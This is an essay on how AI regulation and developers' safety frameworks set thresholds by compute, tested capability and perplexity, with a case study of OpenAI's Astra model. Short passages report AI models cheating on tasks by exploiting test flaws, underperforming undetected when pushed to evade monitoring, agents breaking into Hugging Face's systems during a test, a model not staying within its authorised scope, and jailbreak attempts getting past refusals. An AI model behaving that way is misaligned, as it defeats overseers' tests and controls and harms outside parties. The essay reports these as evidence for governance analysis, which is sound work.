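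Somebody also has to measure the frontier. Developers have the best access to their own models, but they would be deciding their own legal status, and could choose favourable tests or give the model too little computation to do well. A government institute would be more neutral, but it would need access to every serious competitor's models, including foreign ones and those used only internally. If the frontier advances 12 points a year, a 2-point error shifts a model's position relative to it by two months, and a different mix of tests could shift it further.

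A developer also could not know before training whether the law would apply, because that depends on what its competitors release in the meantime. A fixed compute threshold is therefore better for duties that start during training, such as protecting the model against theft. Relative performance could help officials decide which models below that threshold to test, or when to change the threshold.

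SB 53 comes close to the second of these uses. The Department of Technology must recommend changes that keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". To do that well, it will have to judge once a year where the frontier is, which is much easier than ranking every new model. But with a four-month lag, open models could pass the frontier identified in one review well before the next.

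## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Developers can test a trained model's capabilities instead of guessing them from the computation used to train it. Several large developers have based capability thresholds on such tests and included them in their safety frameworks, which are company policies on the precautions models need as they become more capable. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments. California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but largely lets them set the thresholds.

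### Between compute and risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) place capability between training compute and risk. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. AI regulators have too little data on past incidents to calculate risk that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for precautions, and risk estimates to help set the capability threshold.

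Capability is a closer proxy for risk than compute because a capability test doesn't depend on how the developer built the model. A test can reveal dangerous abilities in a distilled model that falls below a compute threshold. However, developers can't test a model until it is at least partly trained.

Even a perfect test would not measure risk. Suppose N people a year try to build a biological weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁. For small probabilities, the added risk of an attack is about:

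N × (p₁ − p₀)

If society will accept an added risk of disaster of 1 in 1,000 a year and 50 people try to cause one, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. If 500 people try, the limit for the same model falls to 1 in 500,000. A developer cannot learn how many people will try by testing its model. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on possible attackers. They also found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and seldom asked how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

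### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help |
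| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

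These are functional definitions, and none contains a test score. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that serve as warning signs, and can add slower studies such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. A board committee oversees them.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 text did not yet specify any.

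For the High level in biology, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small gains from successive models add up. Suppose a novice had a 1 percent chance of success with 2021 tools, each new model adds one percentage point, and the limit is an increase of three points. The fourth model would exceed the limit, whereas no model would if each were compared only with its predecessor.

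Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause is partly reasonable, because a safeguard achieves less when an attacker can use a rival's model. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' models as part of the baseline, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

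### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the process of developing a new weapon, according to the summary of the current wording in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

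Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a capability level, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. According to the notes, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it saved even experts a lot of time. Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

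Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, since that would mean letting people build weapons, so developers test the steps instead. OpenAI's framework divides the process into five steps: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If a novice has a 50 percent chance at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. A model that makes one step certain raises that chance to only 6 percent, while one that raises every step to 90 percent brings it to 59 percent. A modest improvement on every step can therefore matter much more than an impressive result on one. Practical laboratory skill is the hardest part to test, because a written exam barely covers it.

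### Risk tiers under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and companies that sign it commit to its measures. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises its safety chapter, which requires a signatory to identify systemic risks, test its model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The signatory must also define its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is unacceptable by those criteria, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has added protection and reassessed the risk.

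So after a model crosses the EU's compute threshold, the developer sets the next threshold itself, much as banks do when they use their own risk models. Suppose two companies have identical models that can guide a novice through four of the five steps above. The company whose tier begins at four steps has to act on this result, but the one whose tier begins at five does not.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the systemic risk in cybersecurity as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. Companies acting in good faith could easily disagree about what counts as significant.

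Signatories must review their framework at least once a year and give the Commission's AI Office the full version within five business days of confirming it. Officials can then compare companies' tiers and question the loosest ones. Outsiders can do this only with the parts that companies publish.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI saw in advance that its models were approaching its cybersecurity thresholds. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden data, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

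On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor,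 GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence, because whether an exploit works is unambiguous. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published account describes only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same elsewhere, and cautiously concluded that it could.

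OpenAI released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the advanced cyber capabilities and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI argued that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release the model. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters and monitoring.

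A Critical designation therefore did not keep Astra off the market. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. Releasing the model may have been the right decision, especially if defenders needed it to find flaws before attackers did. But OpenAI wrote the condition for ending the halt, and it would lose money from a longer one.

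### Precautionary classification

When a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability, the burden of proof is on showing that the model is safe, so a model with inconclusive test results gets the stricter treatment until better evidence arrives. For Astra, this brought some controls forward by 25 days.

The case for doing so depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is really above the threshold, L the harm the extra safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of those safeguards. Precaution is worthwhile if:

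p × L > C

If L is 20 times C, the developer should act once p exceeds 5 percent. A developer that waits until the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold would act much too late.

Acting on a threshold does burden developers, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools after the August finding. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored. The company also paused some training for two weeks, but it is hard to say how much of that the threshold caused, because OpenAI also cited an incident in July. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

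Precaution also makes the category less informative. When a company treats every new model as High, outsiders can no longer tell which models met the threshold in testing and which only might have. The company also has less reason to find out, because it already applies the safeguards. This is acceptable as a temporary measure, but if it becomes permanent, the threshold no longer distinguishes between new models.

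### One model, several scores

A developer does not want a weaker model, so k in the bunching model is high for real capability. But k can be very low for measured capability, because a tester can lower a score by allowing fewer attempts or giving the model worse tools. Scores can also differ widely when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test.

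For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 40 percent. If the tester drops the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57 percent. If cheating counts as success, it is 70 percent. Only the first rate is below the 50 percent that defines the time horizon.

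A law that covered any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, would exclude Sol on the first of METR's figures and include it on the other two. There are reasonable arguments for both results. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, but cheating can take skill and can lead to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures mainly show that the tasks are too short for such a model.

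A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of reasoning, gave Astra two scores on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare models and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A threshold at 80 percent would have included Astra only under the second set-up.

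The standard set-up is fairer for ranking competitors, but the higher score is usually the better guide for a safety threshold, because an attacker will use whatever tools work best. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls for testing with the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might achieve.

Small tests add random error. If a threshold requires 60 percent on a test of 20 problems, a model that solves 55 percent of such problems on average will still reach it about 41 percent of the time. Prompt wording can also affect results. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which small changes to a prompt's form made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. They propose that an authority set an acceptable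 failure rate and that statisticians certify whether a system meets it. Their method covers random errors but not deliberate attacks, so it suits an automatic braking system much better than a model that somebody wants to misuse.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. They could also underperform on purpose, in which case OpenAI's framework says to assume a cautious upper estimate of ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, although in OpenAI's tests it tended to break safety restrictions less often than Sol. The possibility of undetected underperformance still makes low scores harder to trust than high ones. A working exploit proves that a model can write it, but a model that fails in a test may still have the ability.

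### Revision by the companies themselves

Governments let some thresholds drift by leaving them alone. AI developers can move theirs by rewriting them, often within months.

OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped the two lowest levels, which the company said had not affected its decisions. The revision also removed persuasion from the tracked categories and made nuclear and radiological risks a subject for further research. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that the company could address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. With persuasion removed, no level of persuasive ability triggers the framework's safeguards.

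Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy only models that were sufficiently far below the next capability threshold or had the required safeguards. The revision separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The new version also adds regular public risk reports and a set of safety goals. Anthropic said capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

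Critics saw the change as a retreat. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer's headline was "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic's position has some force, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But a commitment that applies only when the company is well ahead gives the least protection under close competition, when the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest.

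Both companies slowed down later in the year, so the headline was not entirely accurate. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The critics were still right that such pauses now depend more on a company's decision at the time than on an earlier promise.

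Smaller edits can also change which models fall into a category. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, after readers found the first wording unclear. Version 3.3 then changed the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier text covered models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new text covers models that could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helps such a team and cannot replace a top specialist fits the literal wording of the old description better than the new one. Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 after the change, so it is hard to know whether the result would have been the same under the earlier wording.

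Some of these revisions were probably improvements, since the first thresholds described models that did not exist yet. A company could apply both the old and the new wording to its next few models and publish both results, which would make it easier to check whether it revised the threshold in good faith.

OpenAI is moving away from relying on capability levels alone. In August it said it would revise its framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the change to Astra approaching the Critical level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Each review considers the model's capabilities together with its access and safeguards. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed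 more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A threshold based only on capability would not detect that problem.

### A common measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds.

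Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is calculated from the loss, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next):

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method, even if the compute stays the same, so a perplexity threshold avoids one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold.

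*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the proposal but describes two other weaknesses. Perplexity reflects only the initial training, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and could do far more. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each divides text into tokens differently.

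Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. One divides the passage into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4. The other uses 200 longer tokens, so its loss is 2.5 per token and its perplexity about 12.2. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, since both models have a loss of 0.5 per character. It would not correct for one developer having trained on text that resembled the test passage.

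InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges both weaknesses. It also reports that outsiders cannot verify the company's figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity could be a better first filter than compute if an independent body ran the test on text that no developer had seen. It could not replace tests for specific dangers, and OpenAI does not suggest that it should.

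### Outside evaluators

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that developers will write many of the details for now. They think regulators should begin with broad principles, because the risks are poorly understood and developers know most about their own systems, and replace more of the principles with specific rules as knowledge improves. Because they assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers apply the principles.

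In the measurement disputes, outside evaluators disclosed uncertainty that a developer could have hidden by reporting only the most convenient number. METR published the figures that resulted from different treatments of cheating, and ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores. Outsiders can also repeat a test with a different set-up or notice that a company has changed its definition.

Outside evaluators usually work on the developer's terms. OpenAI's framework provides for outside tests when the company thinks they are warranted and they are available and feasible. An evaluator that gets a weakened version of the model, or only a few days with it, may miss a dangerous ability. A developer that also chooses and pays its evaluators can favour lenient ones, as the arrangers of securitisations could with rating agencies. Koessler and colleagues suggest using several assessors and asking each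 to judge only one step of a possible attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall result.

An evaluator's mandate matters as much as its independence. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will check whether a developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. A developer with a very high threshold could pass easily. To correct that, someone other than the developer would need the authority to say that the threshold is set at the wrong level.
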